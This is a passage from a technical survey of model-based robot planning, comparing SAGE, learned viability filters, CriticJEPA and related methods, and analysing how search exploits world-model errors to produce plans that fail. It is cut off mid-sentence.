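SAGE scored higher on every task, though by 0.2 points or less on two of them. The gain in Maze2D could be due to chance (p = 0.152), which Lu and colleagues attribute to a ceiling on scores in the two smaller mazes. In the large maze, the score rose from 197.4 to 200.6, about a tenth of the 33 points that Wang and Tsuruoka gained there by penalising plans for overlapping known walls. The two planners differ in too many ways for this to show that the map-based check is better. DV's critic alone scored 15 points more than Wang and Tsuruoka's, so it may have ranked fewer impossible plans first, leaving less to correct.

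The intervals describe variation between episodes, and the comparison doesn't show how much the gain would change with newly trained networks. This may matter, because DV's average over the same 18 tasks is 96.8 in the scores published by Lu and colleagues (2025) but 95.6 in the reproduction used to evaluate SAGE, a difference of more than half of SAGE's gain. In Maze2D, the published DV average of 163.6 is even slightly higher than SAGE's. The biggest improvement, from 90.0 to 96.6 on one of the Kitchen datasets, shrinks to 2.6 points against the published score of 94.0. The reproduced planner is still the right baseline because it shares its networks with SAGE, but an average gain of two points from one set of networks is modest evidence.

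The SAGE experiments may have spaced planned states further apart than the one time step in SAGE's listed configuration. With one-step spacing, DV originally averaged 142.4 in Maze2D and 57.8 in AntMaze. The reproduced DV scored 161.6 and 81.6, close to the original results with states 15 and 25 steps apart. If the SAGE experiments used these wider spacings, ten transitions covered 150 or 250 time steps, and one inferred action couldn't determine where the agent would be at the end of each transition. The energy would then measure whether a longer movement looks typical of the data, which is closer to a familiarity check than to a test of dynamics.

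Lu and colleagues also compared DV with methods that add feasibility to Diffuser. In Maze2D, guidance by the restoration gap averaged 135.5 and LoMAP's projection averaged 136.3. Both improved on Diffuser's 119.5 but scored far below DV, which used no feasibility check. In AntMaze, LoMAP scored 34.2 and DV scored 81.6. They conclude that feasibility filtering by itself doesn't solve these tasks, which makes sense because a feasible plan can lead away from the goal. But DV also differs from Diffuser in its network, the spacing of its plans and the way it obtains actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect. Running LoMAP on DV's generator would be more informative.

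On walking and running, LoMAP and DV scored almost the same (82.8 and 82.9). On one hopper dataset, LoMAP scored 93.7 and SAGE scored 83.9. DQL, a diffusion policy that generates the next action without a plan, did better than all of them on these tasks, with an average of 89.1.

Lu and colleagues report a 6.8% increase in planning time in the paper. This matches the Kitchen figure in their conference slides, where the increase ranges from 4.2% in AntMaze to 8.8% for half-cheetah.

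### Prefix length, quota and penalty

Lu and colleagues varied the three settings one at a time. Scores typically improved as $K$ grew from very small to moderate values, and could fall again from about 20 steps. They suggest that prediction errors accumulate over long prefixes, but the energy doesn't obviously have this problem, since each of its terms starts from the planned state rather than the previous prediction. Their other explanation, that longer prefixes dilute brief violations, fits the energy better. A single impossible step with an error of 1 adds 0.1 to the energy when $K$ is 10 and only 0.05 when $K$ is 20. Longer prefixes may also penalise harmless inaccuracies late in the plan, in steps the machine will replace before reaching them.

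Checking only a short prefix, by contrast, misses violations late in a plan, such as the wall at the end of the corridor described in the previous section.

Keeping every candidate brought the results close to those of DV's critic alone. The penalty still applied, so at a weight of 0.1 most of the benefit seems to come from the gate. A much larger weight favoured plans that are easy to predict, such as standing still, over plans with high returns.

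Strict filtering also removes good plans, as described in the second section. The standard quota always discards ten of the 50 plans, even when all of them are feasible. The loss in plan quality is small if energy is unrelated to the score. With normally distributed scores, the best of 40 plans is on average only 0.09 standard deviations worse than the best of 50. The loss is larger if the best plans tend to be unusual and therefore have higher energies.

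The quota fails more seriously when many plans are infeasible. If 20 of the 50 are infeasible, a perfect detector ranks all 20 as the worst, but the quota removes only ten, so a quarter of the remaining plans are still infeasible. The penalty then has to stop those ten from winning, and at a weight of 0.1 it subtracts only 0.1 points for each unit of energy. Such batches may not be rare. Lee and Choi's counts in the last section suggest that Diffuser's wall crossings are concentrated in certain pairs of start and goal, so a planner could have almost no infeasible plans in one situation and many in another.

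Unlike a quota, an absolute threshold would keep nearly all the plans when all are good and reject most of them when most are bad. The designer could measure the energy of recorded transitions that the predictor hasn't seen in training, and reject plans with energy above, say, the 99th percentile. But generated states are noisier than recorded ones, so the threshold would need some allowance for the extra noise in each task, and the planner would need a fallback for batches in which no plan passes. A quota avoids both problems, which helps to explain how Lu and colleagues could use one setting for all 18 tasks.

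### When every step is possible

Transition error can't detect a dead end. In the first section, a point mass accelerated towards a wall 1.6 m away until it could no longer stop in time. Each step towards the wall obeyed the rules of motion, so the transition error was zero.

The states from which a system can still avoid failure form its viability kernel. For a system with deterministic dynamics $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$ and a set of safe states $\mathcal S_{\text{safe}}$, this is

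$$\mathrm{Viab} = \{\, s_0 : \text{there are } a_0, a_1, \ldots \in \mathcal A \text{ such that } s_t \in \mathcal S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t \,\}$$

It is the largest control-invariant set that contains only safe states. A dead end is a safe state outside the kernel.

For the point mass, a position $x$ and a forward speed $v$ are viable if $x + v^2/4 \le 1.6$, where $v^2/4$ is the distance needed to brake at 2 m/s². If the mass starts at 0 m and 1 m/s, an acceleration of 1.75 m/s² brings it to 0.72 m and 1.875 m/s. The sum is just under 1.6, so the mass can still stop if it brakes fully from then on. With an acceleration of 2 m/s², the sum is 1.75, so the mass will certainly hit the wall, although it is still 0.85 m away.

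Random disturbances complicate the definition of a dead end, because an unlucky sequence of them could make any choice of actions fail. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore considers only the next $T$ steps. Its "unviability kernel" is the set of states from which failure within those steps is very likely, whatever the controls.

### Viability filters for a walking humanoid

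A body with 21 actuated joints has no simple formula like the one for the point mass, so Ioannidis, Reda and colleagues (2025) learned an approximation in *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters*. Their simulated humanoid has to climb platforms, step over hurdles and walk around obstacles. A diffusion planner proposes plans of four footsteps towards a given waypoint, and a controller they had trained beforehand turns the next two footsteps into joint torques. Whether a plan is feasible therefore depends on what this controller can do as well as on physics.

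The viability filter $VF$ estimates how long the humanoid will stay up if it starts with plan $p$ in state $s$:

$$VF(s, p) = \mathbb E\big[ r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, p \big]$$

Each footstep without a fall earns a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.75$, a humanoid that never falls has a value of 4. One that is certain to fall after completing four footsteps has a value of 2.7, which rises to 3.8 if it completes ten. The filter therefore accounts for falls well beyond the plan's four footsteps, but falls more than about ten footsteps away have little effect on it.

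Ioannidis and colleagues mention that a planner could keep sampling until a plan's value exceeds a threshold, such as 95% of the maximum, but they generated a batch and executed the first footstep of the plan with the highest value. The filter therefore ranks plans rather than rejecting those below a threshold, and no second evaluator chooses among the viable ones. The goal enters only through the waypoint, which is given to the generator and, in the obstacle task, also to the filter. The experiments test viability as the ranking score, so they don't show how well it works as a check before another score is applied.

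The filter was trained in two ways. The offline version learned from the humanoid's attempts to follow randomly generated paths. For the platform task, this data contained 350,000 successful plans and 150,000 that ended in a fall. The diffusion planner trained only on the successes, while the filter trained on both and learned to predict the rewards that followed each plan.

For the online version, the humanoid used the planner and the filter together for 100,000 episodes. At each step the planner proposed 200 plans, the humanoid took the first footstep of the one with the highest value (or sometimes a random one), and the filter learned from the result. Its target after a successful footstep was

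$$y = 1 + \gamma \max_{p'} VF(s', p')$$

where $s'$ is the new state and $p'$ ranges over 200 new plans. After a fall the target was 0. Falls made up half of every training batch, because each episode contains at most one.

The maximum corresponds to "there are actions" in the definition of the kernel. The offline version has no maximum. It records what happened when the humanoid kept to a fixed path, so it may give a low value to a state from which a change of plan would have saved the humanoid. But the maximum covers only what the generator proposes, so if a sidestep would prevent a fall and the generator never proposes one, the filter treats the state as a dead end.

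Online training also corrects the filter's selection errors. If the filter overrates a plan, the humanoid tries it and falls, and the fall becomes training data. The second section discussed this remedy as an alternative to a separate check.

The table shows how often the humanoid climbed over a platform without falling, in 100 episodes for each height and method.

| Platform height | Random path | Diffusion planner alone | With offline filter | With online filter |
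|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 91% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| 50 cm | 36% | 81% | 97% | 97% |
| 60 cm | 18% | 64% | 82% | 88% |
| 65 cm | 5% | 21% | 39% | 68% |

The controller had never trained on platforms above 60 cm. Online training made the greatest difference at 65 cm, where few of the planner's proposals succeed.

In the other two tasks, only the filter knew where the hurdles or obstacles were. With 35 cm hurdles, the planner succeeded in 13% of episodes alone, 70% with the offline filter and 83% with the online filter. Much of this gain comes from giving the filter information that the planner didn't have. The platform results are clearer evidence of the filter's effect because both networks received the same description of the terrain.

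For obstacles, Ioannidis and colleagues also tried guidance that pushed the planned footsteps away from the obstacle while the planner removed noise. With a radius of 1.5 m, it succeeded in 63% of episodes, compared with 99% for the online filter. The guidance used the obstacle's position but no information about which footsteps the controller could manage. It took 0.39 seconds to produce one plan, while generating and evaluating 200 plans with the filter took 0.11 seconds.

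The filter helped the planner little when there were only a few plans to choose from. Success rose with batch size and levelled off at about 50 plans.

These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding dead ends and how much from avoiding immediate falls, because Ioannidis and colleagues didn't compare their filter with one that predicts only whether the next footstep will succeed (the same method with $\gamma = 0$). Avoiding immediate falls could account for some of the improvement, perhaps most of it.

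The viability filter also needs many failures to learn from. Collecting 150,000 falls is practical in a simulator but not on a real robot. SAGE needs no failures because it learns what possible transitions look like. The viability filter is itself a critic, rewarded only for staying up. An ordinary critic's scores may also partly reflect viability if the recordings contain failures that lowered the return.

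To handle scenes with platforms, hurdles and obstacles together, Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied the values of three separately trained filters and chose the plan with the highest product. They demonstrate this in a video but give no success rates. The product can overlook dead ends that arise from the combination, because viability under two constraints requires more than viability under each of them. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of states that satisfy each constraint,

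$$\mathrm{Viab}(A \cap B) \subseteq \mathrm{Viab}(A) \cap \mathrm{Viab}(B)$$

and the two sides can differ. Suppose that the humanoid can get past an obstacle only on the left and over a hurdle only on the right. Each filter finds a way to keep walking and gives a high value, but no single path satisfies both. A filter trained on scenes with both could learn this, but it would need new training for every combination.

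## One frozen world model, three sources of candidates

SAGE and the viability filter judge plans that a generator has already produced. A planner can also change where its candidates come from, so that fewer misleading ones reach the evaluator. Liu and colleagues tested how much the source matters in the CriticJEPA experiments. They gave one world model candidates from three sources and executed every candidate from the same starting state to see how well the model had ranked them. They froze the model's weights, whereas Parthasarathy and colleagues retrained their model on the planner's mistakes.

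### A maze with three levels of planning

The world model comes from *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" has to cross a maze that it sees from above. The model has three levels, each with its own latent space. The lowest predicts the effect of motor commands over short steps. The higher levels predict further ahead and use macro-actions, which are vectors that summarise several lower-level actions.

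At the top level, the planner uses gradient search to find a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the goal. The first state on the predicted path becomes the subgoal for the level below, and the lowest level searches for motor commands that reach its subgoal. The evaluator at every level is a distance in latent space.

A model with only the lowest level reached the goal in 18% of episodes, and one with three levels reached it in 73%. This is partly because nearly all places far from the goal are about equally distant from it in the lowest latent space, which gives a search little direction. At the higher levels, the distance rises gradually along the corridors.

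### Eight candidates from each source

Liu and colleagues saved 300 states from 20 episodes, with the full physical state of the simulator and the current subgoal. At each state, they collected eight sequences of motor commands from each source:

- **Gradient search:** the results of eight independent searches. Each started from 100 random sequences, improved them in up to 90 steps and returned the one with the best prediction.
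- **Recordings:** eight sequences from the training data that began in states similar to the current one.
- **Proposals:** eight samples from a generative network that receives the current state and the subgoal.

They executed each candidate for ten steps, or five when the planning horizon was shortest. A candidate's error is the squared latent distance between its endpoint and the subgoal. Optimism is the real error minus the predicted error. The rank correlation is 1 if the model puts the candidates in the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one.

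| Source | Rank correlation | Model picks the best of eight (chance: 12.5%) | Real error of the selected candidate | Mean optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The same model ranked recorded actions fairly well but ranked the results of gradient search no better than chance. Even so, the candidate it selected from the recordings was worse than those it selected from the other sources. The recorded actions began in similar states but led wherever the robot was going at the time, while the other candidates aimed at the current subgoal. If real errors range from 28 to 35 in one pool and from 21 to 25 in another, a random pick from the second pool is better than the best pick from the first.

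The comparison puts gradient search at a disadvantage. Each of its eight candidates had the lowest predicted error of 100, while the recordings and proposals were not selected this way. Selecting the lowest predicted error makes predictions too optimistic even without gradient search. It also leaves candidates with similarly good scores, which are harder to rank. The −0.03 and 17.4 therefore reflect both gradient search and selection. A fairer comparison would have used eight proposals, each with the lowest predicted error of 100.

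### When further search stops helping

Another test tracked real and predicted error during the gradient search at 720 states. The real error was 25.3 at the start, 23.0 after ten steps, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, to about 6.7 at the end, and optimism nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7. The real error rose slightly between steps 10 and 90, so all of the predicted improvement over those steps was optimism.

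We would expect this from the split of the gradient in the second section. Each step follows the sum of two directions, one that lowers the real cost and one that raises the model's optimism. The second can dominate even if the model is accurate. Suppose, for example, that the real cost of an action $a$ is $(a-1)^2$ and the model's optimism is $0.05 \sin(40a)$. The prediction is never wrong by more than 0.05, so the model correctly ranks any two actions whose real costs differ by more than 0.1. But at $a = 0.55$, the real cost has a slope of −0.9 and the predicted cost has a slope of about +1.1, so gradient search moves away from the best action, $a = 1$.

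At the same 720 states, Liu and colleagues also used the model to select from 100 proposals without any gradient steps. The selected proposals had a real error of 20.2, lower than at any measured point of the gradient search. This comparison is fairer than the one in the table because both planners started with 100 sequences.

### A test of the source, not of a filter

All the candidates stayed within the robot's action limits, and the simulator executed every one. In the first section's terms, the action sequences were feasible but their rollouts were wrong. Neither a check on action limits nor transition error measured with the same world model would have flagged any of them.

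The experiment therefore supports controlling which candidates reach the evaluator. It didn't test a dynamics filter, so it can't show whether one would have fixed the results of gradient search. To find out, the experimenters could have removed the sequences on which a separately trained model disagreed with the frozen model, or those flagged by a detector for adversarial plans, then measured how well the frozen model ranked the rest. Such a filter might have left few sequences to rank, because the predictions were so optimistic on average.

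### The planner that came out of it

CriticJEPA replaces gradient search with proposals at all three levels. Its generative networks learn from recordings without rewards. Each recorded action sequence serves as an example of how to get from the state where it began to the state it actually reached, which takes the place of the goal in training. The network learns to turn random noise $x_0$ into the recorded sequence $x_1$ by predicting the direction between them at points along the way:

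$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1, \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb E\, \big\| v_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1, $v_\theta$ is the network and $c$ describes the state, the goal and the time available. Different noise yields different proposals. The planner clips them to the action limits and uses the frozen model to pick the one with the lowest predicted cost $C$. *LeFlow* (2026) similarly uses a learned component to propose latent paths and checks them with rollouts in an unmodified world model.

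A second version of CriticJEPA improves every proposal by a few gradient steps before the model picks one. These steps minimise

$$C(a) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\, \| a - a_{\text{prop}} \|^2$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the original proposal, $d$ the number of values in it and $\lambda = 0.1$. The added term keeps the search near the proposal. The final choice uses $C$ alone.

The table gives success rates in the ant maze, averaged over three separately trained world models. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations per episode, in trillions.

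| Planner | Standard tasks | New tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 67.6% | 74.7% | 131.0 |
| One proposal per level, no selection | 44.7% | 45.3% | 0.25 |
| Best of 100 to 200 proposals per level | 78.7% | 87.3% | 1.62 |
| Best of 25 to 100 proposals per level, five gradient steps | 89.1% | 92.0% | 5.11 |

The last version beat gradient search by 21.5 points on the standard tasks with 1/26 of the computation. A single proposal did much worse than gradient search, so the model's choice among proposals mattered a lot. Giving gradient search more candidates didn't help. Its success rate on one of the three models went from 72% to 70% when the number of random starting sequences at the lowest level rose from 100 to 500.

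With the same number of proposals, success on that model rose from 84.0% without gradient steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. On one version of a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, choosing the best of 100 proposals succeeded in every episode, while using fewer proposals and five gradient steps succeeded in 92%. A single proposal also succeeded every time, so the smaller pool is unlikely to explain the drop. The gradient steps probably made some good plans worse.

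Most of the gain in the ant maze came from proposing motor commands, at the lowest level. Using proposals only at that level raised success from 72.0% to 84.7%, and using them at every level raised it to 86.7%. Using them only at the upper levels lowered success from 72.0% to 63.3%. The upper-level proposals mainly saved computation.

Liu and colleagues also looked at where gradient search placed its top-level subgoals in the maze. They trained a linear function to read the robot's position from a latent state, which worked almost perfectly on real images. In the 24 tasks that gradient search solved in some runs but not in others, 2.34% of subgoals lay inside walls in failed runs, compared with 0.89% in successful runs. The share within 0.8 m of a wall was 14.3% in failed runs and 7.1% in successful ones. Across all 50 tasks, selecting among proposals reduced the share inside walls from 2.31%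 to 0.31%.

A subgoal inside a wall is clearly infeasible, and a gate with a map could remove it. But these figures don't show that such a gate would prevent many failures, since more than 97% of the subgoals in failed runs lay outside the walls. A robot that gets stuck near a wall may also produce more subgoals there, in which case the failure would come before the infeasible subgoals. Positions read from predicted states are also less certain than those read from real images, because a search can produce latent states unlike any that an image would give.

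### Invented macro-actions

Motor commands have physical limits, but a macro-action is a vector that an encoder computes from ordinary actions, so its valid range depends on training. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) points this out and restricts each number in the vector to the range it covered during training. The search can still produce macro-actions that correspond to no real behaviour. For example, if two of the numbers always rose together in training, the limits would still allow a vector in which one is high and the other low.

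In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when CEM searches this space freely. They added an upper level to a frozen single-level world model and tested it on PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block. In one diagnostic, they compared the upper level's predictions with the states in a recorded trajectory. With the macro-actions from that recording, the squared error was 0.081 at the first predicted state and 0.216 at the second. With macro-actions chosen by CEM, it was 0.347 at the first and 0.011 at the second.

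The large first error isn't conclusive, since CEM may have found a different route that also works. The small second error is more suspicious, because the model predicted that the invented macro-actions would end about four times closer to the recorded endpoint than the macro-actions that had actually led there. CEM had optimised the last predicted state, even though the robot steers towards the first predicted state.

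The remedy is to search near real macro-actions. Caselli and colleagues encoded many recorded action sequences into a bank and built each candidate as

$$\xi = \xi_{\text{bank}} + \lambda_{\text{res}}\, \epsilon$$

where $\xi_{\text{bank}}$ is a random entry from the bank, $\epsilon$ a random change and $\lambda_{\text{res}}$ its scale. After each iteration, CEM refits only the distribution of the changes and draws new entries from the bank. The table shows success rates on PushT for goals 25, 50 and 75 steps away.

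| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels, free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Two levels, search near real macro-actions | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, but following one fixed list of subgoals | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

Restricting the search helped at the two longer distances, but it didn't make the upper level reliable. At 50 steps, the two-level planner beat the single-level one only when it chose its subgoals once and kept them. With true future states from the recording in place of the chosen subgoals, success at that distance was 73.3%, so some of the remaining failures came from poor subgoals.

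The results on a cube task were mixed. The restriction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 17 settings in which the upper level planned more than one macro-action. The published figures are also somewhat inflated, because Caselli and colleagues report the best of several settings for each planner. At 50 steps on PushT, they tried eight settings for the two-level planner and three for the one-level planner, so the two-level planner had more chances of a lucky result.

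### Matching the action space to the search

*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the planner free to search but changes what it searches over. CEM normally starts with random actions. For the ant, four steps of eight joint commands make 32 numbers, and random values for them produce twitches instead of strides. A filter that rejected the twitches would leave almost no candidates. If a stride required each number to fall in a particular half of its range, independently of the others, only about one random candidate in four billion would pass.

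Skill-JEPA instead trains an encoder that turns four recorded actions into a vector called a skill, and a decoder that turns a skill back into actions suited to the current state. The training objective makes the distribution of skills match the Gaussian from which CEM draws its first candidates, so a random draw decodes to something like a recorded movement. The world model learns to predict the effects of skills rather than raw actions.

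Couso Coddou and colleagues prove a bound that explains why the match should help. Let $e(s,l)$ be the average distance between the latent state that the model predicts for skill $l$ in state $s$ and the one that follows when the robot executes it. The predicted distance to the goal can then be wrong by at most $e(s,l)$. The model is certain to rank two skills correctly if their real distances to the goal differ by more than the sum of their errors. For the planner's first candidates, drawn from $\pi_0$, the average error satisfies

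$$\mathbb E_{l \sim \pi_0}[e(s,l)] \;\le\; \mathbb E_{l \sim q}[e(s,l)] + B \sqrt{\tfrac12\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of skills in the training data for state $s$, and $B$ is the largest possible error. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. A divergence of 0.02 adds at most a tenth of $B$ to the average error. At 2 or more, the added term is at least $B$, so the bound is uninformative.

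The bound covers only a single prediction step and the first round of candidates, before CEM moves its distribution. It also limits only the average error, and the error for the top-ranked candidate can be much larger, as in the analysis of best-of-N. The bound therefore supports starting the search with plans similar to the training data, but it does not guarantee anything about the plan the search returns.

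Average success on four tasks with goals 80 steps away rose from 42% with raw actions to 62% with skills. For the ant, success with goals two maze cells away rose from 0.4% to 38%. Without the training term that matches skills to the Gaussian, skills did no better than raw actions on one of the four tasks and worse on the other three. The model trained with this term was usually more accurate on the planner's first candidates, as the bound would suggest, but not on recorded data.

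Further search could again lower the success rate. In a two-room task with goals 80 steps away, picking the best skills from a single round of samples succeeded in 94% of episodes, while CEM with repeated rounds succeeded in 69%.

Skills may help for reasons beyond better predictions. On PushT, success improved although the predictions for distant goals did not. Couso Coddou and colleagues suggest that skills also concentrate the search on useful behaviour. *IMWM* (2026) supports this explanation with a test in which the planner used the true dynamics instead of the learned model and still missed good actions, because its limited number of samples rarely landed on them. A restricted source can therefore improve a planner even when there are no model errors to exploit, so a higher success rate alone doesn't prove that exploitation has fallen.

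### Starting from a robot's own policy

A trained robot policy is another source of candidates. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) used a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. The policy proposed eight action sequences at a time, and a world model picked the one it predicted would come closest to a nearby subgoal taken from an expert demonstration. Across 16 simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 65% with the policy alone to 77%. When an untrained world model made the choice, the robot did worse than with the policy alone.

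On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model. Neither an evaluator nor a filter can select a good plan if all eight proposals are poor.

Alrasheed and colleagues also show a failure that no check on dynamics would prevent. They replaced the world model with the simulator itself, so every prediction was exact, and let the planner look five steps ahead. The planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% of the time when it was twenty steps away. It scored candidates by how close they came to the target, but reaching a distant target may first require moving away from it.

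In *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a policy controls a robot arm, and a planner intervenes only when a learned value function indicates that the policy is no longer making progress. CEM then uses a world model to search for a short correction, starting from the policy's next actions and varying them along the directions in which recorded actions varied most. For the main policy tested, CEM searches over 13 numbers, one per direction, instead of the 60 in a sequence of ten actions. Crosby and colleagues describe this as "reducing—though not eliminating" the planner's exploitation of the world model.

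They don't measure exploitation directly. The closest test replaced the recorded directions with generic smooth noise, which lowered success on four tasks from 80.9% to 76.2%. This shows that the choice of variations matters, but the drop could come from a less efficient search or from more exploitation.

Across 3,000 simulated trials on ten tasks, the interventions raised success from 72.6% to 81.5%. Each trial had a counterpart with the same starting conditions and random seed but no interventions, so the experimenters could count both the trials that the interventions helped and those they harmed. The interventions turned 369 failures into successes, about 45% of all failures, but also turned 102 successes into failures, about 5% of all successes.

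Some of the harm came from false predictions about ordinary-looking actions. When the robot was putting a wine bottle on a cabinet, the world model sometimes predicted a successful grasp where the gripper would miss the thin bottle, and the arm occasionally knocked it over. Success on that task fell from 80.3% to 79.3%. The arm could carry out every command in these plans, and the search had stayed close to the policy's own actions, so catching the error would have required a separate test of whether the gripper would hold the bottle.

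## Telling a good plan from an adversarial example

A robot that plans with a learned world model often has no simulator or map it can use to catch a false prediction like the one about the wine bottle. A check then has to use the planned actions, the predicted states and the model's training recordings. Tian and colleagues tested how well such checks work on released world models.

Tian and colleagues compare a bad plan with an adversarial example, an input that an optimiser has changed until a neural network misjudges it. If a program alters an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat, the result may look nothing like a cat. A planner similarly alters actions until the model predicts that they reach the goal, which can produce an adversarial example without an attacker. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts success but execution fails, and genuine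 if execution succeeds.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

They used DINO-WM on Wall and LeWM on TwoRoom and Cube. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent moves between two rooms, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. LeWM, from *LeWorldModel* (2026), learns its image encoder together with its predictor, unlike DINO-WM. Both models predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and a plan covers five blocks.

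The planner was the released CEM described in the first section. The experimenters took the plan CEM would have returned after each of its 30 iterations and executed it from the original starting state. Among the problems solved at some iteration, the adversarial rate is the share that the final plan fails to solve.

| Task | Success at the best iteration | Success after 30 iterations | Problems solved at some iteration | Of these, failed by the final plan |
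|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 122 of 148 | 64 (52%) |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 152 of 200 | 25 (16%) |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 165 of 200 | 12 (7%) |

Over the same iterations, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200. On Wall, extending the search to 60 iterations lowered success further, to 28%.

The adversarial rate probably overstates the damage, because a problem counts as solved if any of 30 plans succeeds. A plan that ends close to the success threshold could pass in one iteration and fail in the next by chance. The drop in overall success is less affected by this chance variation, and it is large only on Wall.

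Wall also has a fault in its training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final plan succeeded on 82% of problems and the adversarial rate fell to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original positions hardly helped. The most striking result therefore comes largely from a data error that the model's normal validation loss did not reveal.

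The same test covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven had adversarial rates between 14% and 68%, and these included both CEM and MPPI and all three world models. The other six had rates of 8% or less. With DINO-WM on PushT and PointMaze, CEM lost none of the problems it had solved. Whether longer search does harm therefore depends on the model and task.

### Five scores that miss most failures

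A detector for failing plans could reject them after the search. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this purpose on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration. They measured how well each score separated later plans that failed from those that still succeeded.

| Score | AUROC on Wall | AUROC on Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
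| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Even the highest AUROC, 0.63, is too low for a useful gate. If the scores of good and bad plans are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that rejects 10% of the good plans rejects only 21% of the bad ones. With an AUROC of 0.98, which SAGE's energy reached on recordings with shuffled actions, the same 10% cutoff would reject 95% of the bad plans.

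The predicted cost doesn't distinguish good plans from adversarial ones because CEM has already minimised it for every plan. The predicted states aren't much more informative. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. A familiarity check on those states evaluates a plausible outcome that the plan won't produce. Checking predicted positions against a map has the same limitation, because it can reject only plans whose predicted path crosses a wall.

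Clipping actions to the training range raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%. On TwoRoom, it reduced the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% but also reduced success from 77% to 70%. A low adversarial rate therefore doesn't prove that a planner is good, because a planner that rarely finds a solution has few that can turn out to be adversarial. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

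These results don't rule out using novelty scores as a penalty during the search. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* reports that its reconstruction penalty helped a version of DINO-WM trained on small datasets. The average distance from the goal shape fell from 9.23 to 5.37 for a cloth, from 1.39 to 1.01 for a rope and from 0.39 to 0.36 for a pile of particles. The evidence is weak because each task had only five scenes and its result comes from the best of several penalty weights. But a penalty is easier to get right than a detector, because it only has to rank candidates for the same problem.

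### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check, which tests whether the predicted states match the planned actions, also serves as a penalty inside the search. Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) had already used this idea in *ACID*, where an inverse-dynamics network infers the action behind each predicted transition and the search penalizes the plan if the inferred action differs from the planned one. They report better planning with four world models on six tasks.

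Tian and colleagues had the network infer the sum of the actions instead of each single action, because their world models predict only one state for every five actions. Suppose that an agent's movement is the sum of its actions. The blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 2, 0, 0) both move it five units, so the single actions can't be inferred from the start and end states alone. If the network predicts 1 for every action, the second block gets a squared error of 8, even though it leads exactly to the end state that the world model predicted. The sum is 5 for both blocks. On TwoRoom, a network predicted the sum almost perfectly (an $R^2$ of 0.96), but it predicted the single actions no better than if it had always predicted their average.

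The check works as follows:

1. Before planning, engineers train a small network $g_\phi$ on the recordings. It receives the latent states of two consecutive frames and learns to output $s(a_t)$, the sum of the block of actions between them.
2. In each CEM iteration, the world model predicts the states that follow from every candidate.
3. The network infers the sum of each block from the predicted states before and after it.
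4. The planner computes the average squared difference between the inferred and planned sums, called the residual $r$.
5. It adds the residual to the predicted cost $\hat c$ and chooses the elites by the total.

For a plan with $H$ blocks, the residual and the new cost are

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| g_\phi(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2, \qquad \tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\, \frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a)$$

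where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current iteration and $\beta$ a weight. The experimenters chose $\beta$ from four values between 0.25 and 2, using about 50 separate problems for each task.

The residual adds information because $g_\phi$ learns from real transitions, whereas the predicted states come from the world model. The error on Wall is an example. Suppose a block of actions sums to 10, so the agent will move 20 units, but the world model predicts a movement of 10. In the recorded images, a movement of 10 goes with actions that sum to 5. If $g_\phi$ has learned that relationship, it infers 5 instead of the planned 10, and the plan gets a penalty.

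To change which plan wins, the penalty has to outweigh the model's mistaken preference. With $\lambda = \beta\,\sigma(\hat c)/\sigma(r)$, the planner prefers the genuine plan to the adversarial one if

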